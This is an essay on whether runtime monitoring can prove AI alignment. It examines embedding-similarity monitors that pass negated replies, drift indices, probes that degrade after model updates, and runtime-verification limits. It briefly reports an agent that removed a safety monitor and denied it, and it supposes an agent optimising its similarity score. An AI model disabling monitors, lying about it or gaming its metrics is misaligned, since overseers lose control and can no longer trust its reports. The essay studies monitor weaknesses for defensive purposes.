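# Can runtime measurement prove that an AI system is aligned, or only that a proxy is satisfied?

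## Alignment, proxies and what can be measured while a system runs

An AI system is aligned when it acts as the people it serves intend in every situation it will meet, including those nobody has observed. Organisations that deploy AI systems usually monitor them with software that computes scores from what the systems write and do. People sometimes offer good scores as proof that a system is aligned. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean by "aligned" and "proof", since both words have several common meanings.

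### Behaviour and aims

In one sense of "alignment", which *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) calls task reliability, an AI is aligned if it does what we want and misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output. A chatbot that invents a fact is misaligned in this sense, whatever the cause. A second sense concerns what the system is optimising for, meaning the state of affairs that its behaviour tends to bring about. This sense comes from the worry that a very capable system might pursue an objective its makers never meant to give it, and hide this until nobody could stop it. The paper also describes a third usage, which concerns AI's effects on society. The first two senses can conflict. Reducing a model's false statements makes it more reliable, but someone worried about its aims may object that this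 makes a possibly misaligned system more competent.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, cites a common definition of alignment that covers goals, values and behaviour. It also acknowledges that scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals or values today's leading systems have, if any. Partly for this reason, most current research tries to make AI behave as intended and doesn't address its goals or values.

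*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about whether good behaviour is enough. Simplicia, the optimist, argues that people only need an AI to compute nice behaviour, just as nobody minds whether an actress playing a drunk is really drunk, as long as she stays in character. Doomimir, the pessimist, answers that if a con man repays a $5 loan only in the hope of a larger one, the repayment is no reason to lend him more. Simplicia's best reply is that a mismatch with what people intended must still show up in behaviour under some conditions. She mentions a video-game agent that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand edge of each level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent could carry on to the right-hand edge anyway, but moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to fix this. Doomimir asks whether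 she could have predicted that failure before seeing it.

Much of this disagreement goes away if "behaviour" means behaviour in every situation. A system that would always act as intended gives its users nearly all they could ask for, whatever goes on inside it. But people only observe a sample of its behaviour, and its aims matter because they affect what it does outside that sample. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on how the company wants its models to behave, acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in situations that differ from training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems grow more capable, because a system with bad aims may find good behaviour useful.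 *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) counts even a correct action as a form of misalignment if the internal reasons for it are wrong. That seems too strict, unless the wrong reasons would at some point produce a wrong action.

Behaviour is still important evidence. As *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues, claims about a system's inner character cannot outweigh a record of repeated harm. A single bad outcome is weaker evidence. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none, so assessors should judge a system against intentions fixed in advance.

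### What a developer says it wants

Some developers now publish such intentions. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Suppose an engineer had to write a program that scored each of them.

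A program can check a sentence against a reference text, but that only tests whether the sentence is accurate, not whether the model is honest. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines dishonesty as asserting something contrary to what the system internally "believes", and distinguishes it from incompetence, where the system never formed an accurate belief. The same false sentence could result from either. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can in some cases suggest what the model treats as true, but that falls short of measuring it.

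Care is harder to measure. It means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on. Most of those circumstances lie outside the conversation, and OpenAI says that the model rarely has information about a user's full situation, intent or later use of the answer. A monitor limited to the conversation has no more information than the model. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This change happens in the person and may take weeks to appear.

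Even faithfulness to a user's intent depends partly on what the user would have wanted on reflection, which no log records. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes guidance that the model should consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or to a chance to think again. The model should raise such points without treating its prediction as the user's decision.

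Mowshowitz also observes that the five values often conflict, so even measuring all five perfectly would not settle how much of one to give up for another. OpenAI tests its models against the Spec with a small set of scenarios meant to cover as many of its assertions as possible. This is a reasonable stand-in for the target. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Runtime measurements and proxies

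A runtime measurement is a number or verdict that a program, called a monitor, computes from a system's outputs, actions or internal states while the system operates. The monitor raises an alarm when a reading crosses a threshold or breaks a rule. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources, and its catalogue gives a fair idea of the data monitors use.

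Many runtime measurements use a system's outputs. A monitor can send each request and reply to a second language model for grading, or it can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts, with similar lists for texts used in similar ways. For agents, which take actions as well as write replies, a monitor can also check the trace, the recorded sequence of events in one run, including which tools the agent called, in what order, and with what inputs. An agent can reach a correct answer through an unsafe action, and you can't tell this from the answer alone. Measurements of internal states use the numbers inside the network, for instance to estimate whether a model treats a statement as true. The reasoning that many models write out before they answer falls between the two, because it is an output that people read as a sign of what is going on inside the model.

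Someone has to choose a baseline and a threshold before runtime measurements can yield a verdict, and Naveed and colleagues note that the same metric can support different conclusions depending on those choices. The monitor also has to stay in place. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

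Most runtime measurements are proxies. A proxy is a quantity that people measure because they cannot measure the thing of interest directly. School test scores stand in for learning, and lines of code for a programmer's productivity. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* uses both to illustrate Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. A proxy can mislead even when nobody uses it as a target. Suppose a bank's model approved 60% of loan applications in spring and 45% in autumn. Engineers call this prediction drift and can see it at once, but until the bank learns who repaid, nobody can tell whether the model got worse or the applicants got poorer. Naveed and colleagues likewise note that engineers can observe drift without knowing the true outcomes, but that drift alone does not establish worse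 performance.

Of the 78 sources in the review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation of how well it works, 24 report offline or controlled evaluations, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. The review lists "reasoning and alignment" among the properties that people monitor, but defines it as the legibility and correctness of a model's reasoning relative to its goal. That is far narrower than acting as intended in every situation, and all the coverage comes from outside the academic literature. Jha and colleagues ask researchers to distinguish alignment as an ideal from the "alignment proxies" they use in experiments, advice that applies at least as well to people who label monitoring dashboards.

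### A refund agent

Suppose a shop lets an AI agent answer customers' questions about refunds. Staff have written approved replies to common questions, including "You are eligible for a refund within 30 days." Each time the agent replies, a monitor computes the embedding similarity between its reply and the approved one, usually as the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. The shop sets a threshold of, say, 0.90, and any lower score raises an alarm.

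A customer who bought a kettle last week asks about returning it, and the agent writes, "You are not eligible for a refund within 30 days." The reply is wrong, though it differs from the approved one by a single word. The shop wants customers to get correct answers and the refunds they are due, but it measures how close a reply is to an approved text, so the wrong reply may well pass.

### Three meanings of "prove"

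In logic and mathematics, a proof deduces a conclusion from premises, so the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If the shop installs a faultless filter that blocks every reply containing the word "not", then no reply containing "not" reaches a customer. Formal verification gives this kind of proof. Engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, which is a requirement written exactly enough for a machine to check. Such a proof guarantees only the stated conclusion. The filter would still let through "Refunds are unavailable for this order", because that reply doesn't contain "not".

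Statistical confidence, by contrast, describes the method used to make an estimate. Suppose the shop draws 200 of last month's replies at random, and a member of staff checks them and finds four wrong. A standard 95% confidence interval for that month's error rate then runs from about 0.5% to 5%. If the shop repeated the exercise many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The result depends on the replies being drawn at random and checked competently, and it applies only to that month.

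Finally, people say that something "proves" a claim when they mean that it is evidence for it. An observation supports a hypothesis if it is likelier when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and Bayes's rule says by how much:

odds after = odds before × (chance of a pass if the reply is good ÷ chance of a pass if the reply is bad)

Suppose 98% of the agent's replies are good, and that 99% of good replies and 95% of bad ones pass the similarity threshold. A pass is then very weak evidence, raising the probability that a reply is good from 98% to 98.1%. If only 10% of bad replies passed, a pass would raise it to 99.8%. So the value of a pass depends heavily on how often bad replies pass, which the similarity score doesn't measure.

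The two characters in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* also argue about this sense. Simplicia says that people can form educated guesses about what a system is optimising for. When Doomimir scoffs at "guesses", she corrects herself to "probabilistic beliefs". Such beliefs can be well founded, but people still need a basis for the equivalent of that 95%.

### Four claims

When the refund monitor shows green, someone might assert any of these:

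1. The reading is within its threshold.
2. This session was acceptable.
3. Future sessions will be acceptable.
4. The system is aligned.

The claim about the reading is arithmetic, so anyone with the two texts, the embedding model and the threshold can recompute the score and prove the claim deductively. They can prove the same claim about the kettle reply if it scores 0.90 or more.

For the session to be acceptable, the reply must be correct for this customer's order, and the agent must also take the right actions. The agent might send the approved sentence word for word but never issue the refund, or send it to someone who bought the goods 60 days ago. The similarity score would not detect either error. A member of staff with the order record and the trace could usually judge the session in a few minutes, using a standard the shop had written beforehand. The same check would sometimes clear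 a session that the monitor had flagged, since a good reply in unusual words can score badly.

A claim about future sessions rests on the assumption that they will resemble past ones, since nobody can inspect them yet. Statistical confidence carries over for as long as that resemblance holds. According to Naveed and colleagues, it can break down when incoming data change, components that feed the model fail, or somebody updates the model or the application around it. In the shop, for example, if management cuts the returns period to 14 days and nobody rewrites the approved replies, the agent can keep giving the old answer with similarity scores as high as before.

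The claim that a system is aligned covers every situation it will meet, including kinds that no past session contained. For example, a customer may try to talk the agent into paying twice, the shop may let it issue refunds without sign-off, or the monitor may be down for an afternoon. OpenAI says training can never cover all possible behaviours, because real use contains a long tail of cases that appear only at scale. A record of past sessions has the same gap. Alignment also would not guarantee that every session turns out well. If the database has the wrong purchase date, an aligned agent will still turn away a customer who deserves a refund. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* discusses this sort of accident.

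If "alignment" means an agent's aims, the claim also covers why the agent treats customers well. An agent that aims to get customers the refunds they are due could send the kettle buyer the approved sentence, but so could one that aims to keep its similarity score high.

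## What embedding similarity measures and what it misses

The refund monitor flags the wrong reply about the kettle only if the embedding model places that reply far enough from the approved one.

### From a text to an alarm

An embedding model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token. The layers of the network then adjust each list based on the surrounding tokens, so "return" gets different numbers in "return a kettle" and "return on investment". Finally, the model reduces these lists to a single list, called the embedding, often by averaging them or by keeping only the last token's list. An embedding usually contains several hundred numbers or more. Developers commonly train these models on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. They don't choose what each number stands for,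 but adjust the network until these pairs get nearby embeddings and unrelated texts get distant ones.

To compute the cosine similarity of two embeddings, a program multiplies them number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the two lengths:

cosine(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + ...) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of an embedding is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The cosine is 0 when two embeddings are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

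Imagine an embedding model that gives each text only three numbers. The first two reflect topic and wording, and the third is positive if the text grants a refund and negative if it refuses one. Real embeddings are never this tidy. Suppose the model produces these:

- "You are eligible for a refund within 30 days" (the approved reply): (6, 6, 1)
- "You are not eligible for a refund within 30 days": (6, 6, −1)
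- "Sure, you have 30 days to send it back for your money": (8, 4, 1)

For the approved reply and the wrong one, the products add up to 36 + 36 − 1 = 71. Both lengths are √73, so the cosine is 71 ÷ 73, or about 0.97. For the approved reply and the reworded one, the products add up to 48 + 24 + 1 = 73, the lengths are √73 and 9, and the cosine is about 0.95. Both replies pass at the shop's threshold of 0.90. If the shop raises the threshold to 0.96 as a precaution, the reworded reply sets off the alarm even though it is correct, and the wrong one still passes.

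Developers set very different thresholds. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, read the code of nine checks of this kind and found thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. The automatic grader in LlamaIndex, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, accepts an answer as correct by default if its similarity to a reference answer is at least 0.8.

Many monitors report drift, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. The monitor in *Recursive Governance* (2026) averages the embeddings of an agent's latest 100 pieces of written reasoning and computes the drift between that average and a baseline, the "Golden Path". *Recursive Governance* describes zero drift as "perfect alignment with the Golden Path". "Alignment" here means only that two lists of numbers point in the same direction, but a manager who saw the phrase on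 a dashboard could easily take it to mean more. The false alarm rate also depends heavily on how the threshold is set. In the paper, a threshold calibrated on averages of 250 embeddings flagged an unchanged agent about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5% when applied to averages of 100, because the smaller averages fluctuate more.

### The Goal Drift Index

Some researchers combine the cosine with other measurements. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, describe a monitor for AI systems that repeatedly revise their own work. In each cycle a language model answers a task, the system evaluates the answer and writes a prompt asking for a better one, and the model tries again. The worry is that many small revisions could add up to a departure from the intended goal. To detect this, the Goal Drift Index compares each new answer with the first one. It is a weighted sum of four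 components:

| Component | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Embeddings of the first and current answers | 0.38 |
| Distributional | The spread of baseline embeddings and of recent ones | 0.29 |
| Structural | Length, number of lines, code blocks, lists and similar features | 0.21 |
| Lexical | How often each answer uses each word | 0.12 |

Semantic drift is (1 − cosine) ÷ 2, which is 0 for embeddings that point the same way, 0.5 for embeddings at right angles and 1 for opposite ones. Distributional drift is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points in one cloud must move to match another. Structural drift averages the proportional change in each feature, counting any change of 100% or more as 1. Lexical drift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two frequency distributions differ.

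To calibrate the index, people labelled sample answers by whether they had drifted substantially. The researchers then chose the weights that best separated the two groups. They set the threshold at 0.44, which gave the highest F1 score, a measure that balances the share of real drift caught against the share of alarms that are real. The paper says in one place that the calibration used 18 tasks, with three cycles each, and in another that it used six. Even 18 tasks would give only 54 observations, which is few for fitting four weights and a threshold.

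If a revised answer has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the first, its semantic drift is (1 − 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.05. This adds 0.38 × 0.05 = 0.019 to the index, about 4% of the way to the threshold. Even if the two embeddings pointed in opposite directions, the semantic term would add only 0.38, which is too little to trigger the alarm alone. Formatting can matter more. If the index used five structural features, an answer twice as long as the first would add 0.21 ÷ 5 = 0.042 for length alone, and adding a bulleted list where there was none would add the same amount again.

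A component contributes its weight times its value to the index, so its weight alone doesn't show how much it contributes. Sahoo and colleagues cite semantic drift's weight when they call it the dominant contributor. The index averaged 0.354 on the truthfulness tasks. If the typical cosine similarity there was 0.5, which would be low for two answers to the same question, semantic drift contributed 0.095 of that average, or about a quarter.

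The researchers tested the system with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 63 tasks each in programming, mathematics and truthfulness, for up to 20 cycles. Quality scores rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. The mean drift index was 0.320, 0.330 and 0.354 respectively, all below the threshold of 0.44. Separate rule checks logged 170 constraint violations on the truthfulness tasks, including 91 fabrications and 48 overconfident claims, and none on the other tasks. The mean index was therefore only a few hundredths higher on the set of tasks where the model made things up. The formula makes this unsurprising, since an invented fact can closely resemble the first answer in wording, length and layout. With a standard deviation of about 0.12, some individual tasks probably did exceed the threshold, but nothing in the reported results suggests that these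 were the ones with fabrications.

The paper's figures also need some caution. The paper reports that 27.5% of tasks converged, meaning their quality stopped changing, but in the same sentence gives the count as 173 of 189, which is 91.5%, the rate reported elsewhere. The number 170 is given as the count of violations, of "regression events" in which quality fell back, and of tasks that had no such event. The reported total of 3,780 cycles is exactly 20 for each of the 189 tasks, although the system's rules stop a run when it converges, which happened on average around the eighth cycle.

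The choice of baseline is a problem that better bookkeeping would not fix. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the model starts out misaligned, the index measures its distance from misaligned behaviour. If the first answer repeats a popular myth, repeating the myth in every later cycle keeps the index near zero, while correcting it raises the index. The paper also divides each gain in quality by the index to get a "capability alignment ratio", so correcting the myth counts partly as a loss of alignment.

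### Small edits that reverse the meaning

The pattern in the made-up refund embeddings also occurs in real ones. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, used nine embedding models to compare the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, in one case 0.94 against 0.82, and the ninth gave both 0.95. In a larger collection, the models put the paraphrase closer than the negation in 77% of cases where people had rated it nearly equivalent to the original, but only about half the time where people had rated it roughly equivalent.

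A single word has even less influence in a long text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two versions of a sentence of more than forty words about research grants, which differ only in whether funding "may" or "may very well" be available. Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one version raised it to 0.98.

Other small edits can change a sentence's meaning as much as a "not" does. In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) made 373 such edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, for example replacing *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may"), which turns a duty into an option. Because metrics use different scales, Baral measured each drop in score as a share of the gap between the metric's average for identical sentences and its average for unrelated ones. The edits lowered the scores of seven embedding-based metrics by 2% to 4% of that gap. They lowered a count of shared words by 8%, so the embeddings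 responded less to a change in the law than a simple word count did. The drop was 67% for a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another. This comparison may favor the inference model because, as Baral points out, developers train such models largely on similar contrasts. Baral also relied on word definitions and did not ask lawyers to rate the edits.

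Frias audited a deployed monitor that compared rewritten instructions with the originals and raised an alarm if their cosine similarity fell below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of 56 edits that changed the meaning. One of these changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for trial participants who report chest tightness. That edit scored 0.96, which would add less than 0.01 to the Goal Drift Index. The monitor also passed all 15 faithful rewrites, and no text scored below 0.83. Since good and bad rewrites passed at the same rate, a pass was no evidence, by Bayes's rule, that a rewrite had kept the meaning. LlamaIndex's grader did somewhat better at its default threshold, accepting between 43% and 85% of wrong answers depending on the embedding model.

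Frias's explanation is that people usually reverse a sentence's meaning by adding or swapping a word, but restate the sentence by replacing most of its words. In the test texts, reversals shared roughly 72% of their words with the original, and full restatements shared about 6%. Embeddings follow wording closely, so the restatement moved the embedding further than the reversal did in all 180 comparisons. For the same reason, harmless rewording registers as drift. A refund agent that switched to a friendlier tone could set off more alarms than one that started refusing valid claims.

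Embeddings do carry some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and restatements that shared equally many words with the original, the reversal moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two strongest embedding models also separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen reversal, so guessing would get 0.5. However, the best threshold changed a good deal with the amount of word overlap, which is a problem for a monitor because real replies vary in wording. The tests used only ten pairs per condition, so the exact values could easily shift in a larger study.

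Several researchers have tried to make embeddings more responsive to negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains embedding models further on negated and hedged sentences written by a language model. Cao leaves the model unchanged and gives more weight to the numbers in the embedding that best distinguish negations from paraphrases. This improved results on negation tests, but Cao recommends it only for tasks where negation matters. A search engine should arguably treat "refunds are available" and "refunds are not available" as close, because someone searching for the refund policy wants to find both.

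The repairs Frias tried worked poorly on new texts. A check that combined the cosine with word overlap scored 0.75 (0.5 is chance) on the texts used to build it, but 0.53 on texts written separately. An inference model likewise fell from 0.83 to 0.53. Baral's 67% seems at odds with these results. The most likely reason is that Baral produced the statute edits from a dozen fixed rules, while the separately written edits in Frias's test followed no such pattern. The shop could not safely assume that either result would carry over to its customers' messages.

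### How far the score depends on the embedding model

What a cosine of 0.90 means depends on the embedding model. Cao looked at sentence pairs that people had rated as having little or nothing in common. Most models gave these pairs cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but the widely used E5 models gave them cosines between 0.6 and 1. An alarm set to go off below 0.60 would rarely do so under E5, whatever the agent wrote. If the shop's supplier changes the embedding model and nobody resets the threshold, the number of alarms will change even if the agent behaves as before.

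Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that in some models the cosines are arbitrary. They studied a simple kind of model that online services use for recommendations. It learns an embedding for every user and every item, and predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying the two embeddings number by number and adding up the products. If the third number in every user's embedding is multiplied by 10 and the third number in every item's embedding is divided by 10, every prediction stays the same, and under one common training method both versions fit equally well. But the cosines between pairs of users and between pairs of items change. One permissible choice of scale gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0.

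Scale can matter so much that the monitor in the refund example would work if the third number were multiplied by 10. The approved reply would become (6, 6, 10) and the wrong one (6, 6, −10), and their cosine would drop from 0.97 to −0.16. The reworded reply would become (8, 4, 10), and its cosine with the approved one would rise to 0.98.

The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but did not prove it. They found that a different training method gives unique cosines, and suggest training directly on the cosine as a remedy. Developers of many text-embedding models already do this, which makes the cosines less arbitrary but no better for detecting negation. The concern seems more serious for the Goal Drift Index, which uses averages of a language model's internal states, because ordinary language-model training does not particularly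 tend to make the cosine between such averages meaningful.

### When somebody updates the model

A monitor can also pass an embedding to a small classifier, such as one that recognises toxic comments. The classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the text if the total is high enough. Monitors that use a model's internal states often work the same way. The weights are valid only while the numbers keep their meaning. If a developer updates the model that produces the numbers but not the classifier, the classifier will still run, but its output may no longer be accurate.

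Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such updates by adding random noise to the embeddings of online comments. Before the noise, a toxicity classifier had an AUROC of at least 0.85, meaning that it scored a toxic comment higher than a harmless one at least 85% of the time. At a noise level that the paper describes as about 2% of the embedding's length, the AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator monitoring it would have seen a mild dip. The classifier made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8. Its confidence depends only on how far the weighted total is from zero, and the noise often pushed the total to the wrong side of zero without bringing it closer to zero.

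The noise was larger than the abstract's figure of one degree suggests, though. In one version of the experiment, the formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of as many as 1,024 numbers in an embedding whose total length is 1. Even with 896 numbers, the smaller size in the study, the noise has a total length of about 0.6 and turns the embedding by roughly 30 degrees. According to the paper's appendix, real updates also may not resemble this kind of noise.

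Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether classifiers for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusals still worked after real updates to two open-weight models. Their AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases after quantisation, which stores a network's numbers less precisely to save memory, but in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples. The typical loss after fine-tuning was modest, around 0.04 to 0.06, although about one case in seven ended up below 0.70. Classifiers for personal information suffered most and those for refusals least. Retraining the classifiers on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so the relevant information was usually still there in a slightly different form. Duan could also repair the classifiers without new labels, by learning how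 the updated model's activations correspond to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed it.

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that a monitor still works, because it depends only on the order of the scores and ignores the threshold. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the order stays the same, but more harmless prompts score above the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that 1% of harmless prompts would raise a false alarm, then switched to updated versions of the models. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the tests met the criteria that Duan had used to identify outdated classifiers.

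People will notice a flood of false alarms, but an operator might welcome a drop. In one test the false-alarm rate fell by half or more, which meant that the monitor had become more permissive than intended. Running a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model reveals a change in either direction. In the first phase of the study, Shire and Kim brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine tests by resetting the threshold on such prompts. Measuring how many harmful prompts the monitor still catches requires labelled harmful prompts as well.

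### When the right answer changes

Sometimes the agent and its customers behave as before but the correct answers change, as with the shop's shorter returns period. Statisticians describe this with two distributions. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, such as customers' questions, and P(Y|X) is the distribution of correct outcomes for a given input. A monitor without access to correct outcomes can detect a change in P(X), but it cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) that leaves its data the same, whatever calculation it runs.

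In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) tested this on about 590,000 payment transactions. The problem is severe in fraud detection because banks often learn which payments were fraudulent only weeks later, when customers complain. Solozobov introduced artificial changes into the data and simulated periods of 30 to 180 days without outcome data. The monitor detected every change that affected the inputs, including mixed changes that also affected the relation between inputs and fraud. It never detected a change in that relation when the inputs stayed the same. Fraudsters have a strong incentive to cause such changes by making new kinds of fraud look like ordinary payments.

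Standard tests can also miss a change that does leave some mark on the data. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), two common drift tests on the affected feature stayed well short of their alarm levels while a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell substantially. When outcomes aren't available, some tools estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. Solozobov notes that this works only while the confidence remains realistic, and that a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes tends to make a model overconfident. The accuracy estimates are then likely to be too high just when someone needs them. The shop therefore still needs someone who knows the current returns policy to check a sample of replies.

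### Detecting change

Embedding similarity can detect change, at least as long as nobody trains the agent to keep the score high. The metrics in Baral's test scored unrelated sentences between 0.19 and 0.39, on a scale where identical sentences score 1. If a software fault made the refund agent answer every question with delivery times, its similarity scores would drop sharply and the shop would know within minutes. Staff would not have to read a reply first or write a rule about delivery times in advance.

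How much a model's embeddings change is a poor guide to whether the change is harmful. Tonmoy (2026), in *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, altered an E5 model and recorded how many of each text's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. Retraining the model on search queries and adding random noise to the network each preserved about 57% of them. On one search benchmark, performance fell by 1.6 percentage points after the retraining and by 6.6 after the noise. On another, it fell by 2.8 points after the retraining and by 1.3 after the noise. With an older model, BERT, the kind of retraining that changed the embeddings most raised search performance by about 16 points, while another kind that changed them far less raised it by about one. Tonmoy concludes that such metrics are "change detectors", and that estimating the effect of a change requires further information, such as test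 results on the task.

So if the shop's similarity scores drop one afternoon, someone has to read the replies to find out why. Baral likewise recommends using automatic metrics to decide which legal texts people check first, not to certify texts as safe. But staff who start with the lowest similarity scores will reach the kettle reply last, so they should also check a random sample of the replies that passed.

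## What can be proved by watching a system run or by analysing it in advance

The refund monitor compares wording, so a wrong reply can pass it. Suppose the shop replaces it with a monitor that checks exact specifications and records every relevant event correctly. The new monitor can prove some claims about the agent but not others, however long it runs. Engineers can prove a few of the others by analysing the system before it runs.

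### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A trace of the refund agent might record that a request arrives, the agent looks up an order and sends an email, and another minute passes. A specification sorts traces into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. Runtime verification is the study of how to check systems while they run. Researchers in this field usually treat a complete trace as infinite, because a server has no natural stopping point. A monitor only observes the beginning of the trace, called a prefix.

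Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, sorts prefixes by what could come next:

- A prefix is good if every possible continuation satisfies the specification.
- It is bad if every possible continuation violates the specification.
- It is undecided if some continuations satisfy the specification and others violate it.

An undecided prefix is also "ugly" if no finite continuation can settle whether the run satisfies the specification. A monitor outputs "true" for a good prefix, "false" for a bad one and a question mark otherwise. By definition, nothing that happens later can change a "true" or "false" verdict. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) treats the question mark as the absence of an answer, not as a third truth value. The complete run will either satisfy the specification or violate it, but the prefix doesn't determine which.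 A dashboard that shows green whenever there is no alarm will show green for both "true" and "?".

The shop might write the following four requirements for its agent. Nobody has limited what the agent might do next, so every continuation counts as possible.

| Requirement | Can a prefix confirm it? | Can a prefix refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never sends customer data to an outsider | No | Yes |
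| The agent eventually files its report | Yes | No |
| The agent eventually answers every request | No | No |
| The agent answers each of today's requests within 24 hours | Yes | Yes |

One email with a customer's address in it refutes the requirement about customer data. A year without such an email doesn't confirm it, because the agent could send one tomorrow. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement a safety property. The requirement about the report is a co-safety property. Filing the report confirms it permanently, but a delay doesn't refute it, because the agent could still file the report later.

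No prefix settles whether the agent eventually answers every request. The agent may still answer any requests that are waiting, and a request may later arrive that it never answers. Every prefix, including the empty one, is therefore ugly, and a monitor for this requirement would always output a question mark.

A deadline lets a monitor detect violations. If the agent must answer every request within 24 hours, one request that has waited 25 hours is enough to show a violation, but the monitor cannot confirm that the agent meets the requirement while new requests keep arriving. If the requirement covers only today's requests, the monitor will have a definite verdict by midnight tomorrow at the latest. But with a deadline, the shop must count a reply after 25 hours as a failure, although it may have meant "eventually" to allow one.

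The verdict at midnight also depends on the trace continuing until then. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) proved that if runs may stop at any moment, a monitor can reach the right verdict in every case only for trivial requirements, meaning those that every run satisfies or that no run satisfies. This is because the empty trace then counts as a complete run, so the monitor has to give a verdict before anything has happened and can never change it. In the shop, somebody might unplug the server at noon with two requests waiting, so the monitor needs a clock that keeps running after the agent stops.

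Many real requirements combine these types. For example, an agent might be required never to leak data and eventually to file its report. A leak proves a violation, but no prefix can show that the agent will never file. Aceto and colleagues use an example of this form to show that researchers disagree about what "monitorable" means. Bollig's notes define a requirement as monitorable if every prefix has some continuation that leads to a verdict. The combined requirement meets this definition, and so does "never sends customer data". Meeting it guarantees little, because if an agent never leaks anything, a monitor checking for leaks will output a question mark for as long as it runs. A monitor that never gives a verdict also counts as sound in the technical sense, because it never gives a wrong one.

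A monitor can prove that something forbidden or something promised has happened, and it can prove most things about a period that is over. It can't prove that a system is aligned, for the same reason it can't prove that a system "never sends customer data". One unintended act would disprove alignment, but no record of the run so far can rule out a later one. Alignment also covers situations that don't arise during the run, and requirements that compare several runs, such as treating two customers alike if they differ only in their names. A record of a single run can't even show that the system fails in those situations or violates those requirements.

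All of this assumes that the monitor labels events correctly. A program has to decide what counts as "customer data" and who counts as an "outsider". If the agent sends an outsider a customer's address spelled out in words and the program only recognises digits, the trace will contain no leak. The monitor will then report no leak, which is correct for the trace, even though the agent leaked customer data.

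### What an observer can know

The table assumed that the agent might do anything. An observer who knows more about a system can learn more from watching it. Under Bollig's definition, an observer knows a claim if it holds in every possible run of the system that is compatible with the observations so far. The possible runs are given by a model, which is a description of all the runs the system could produce.

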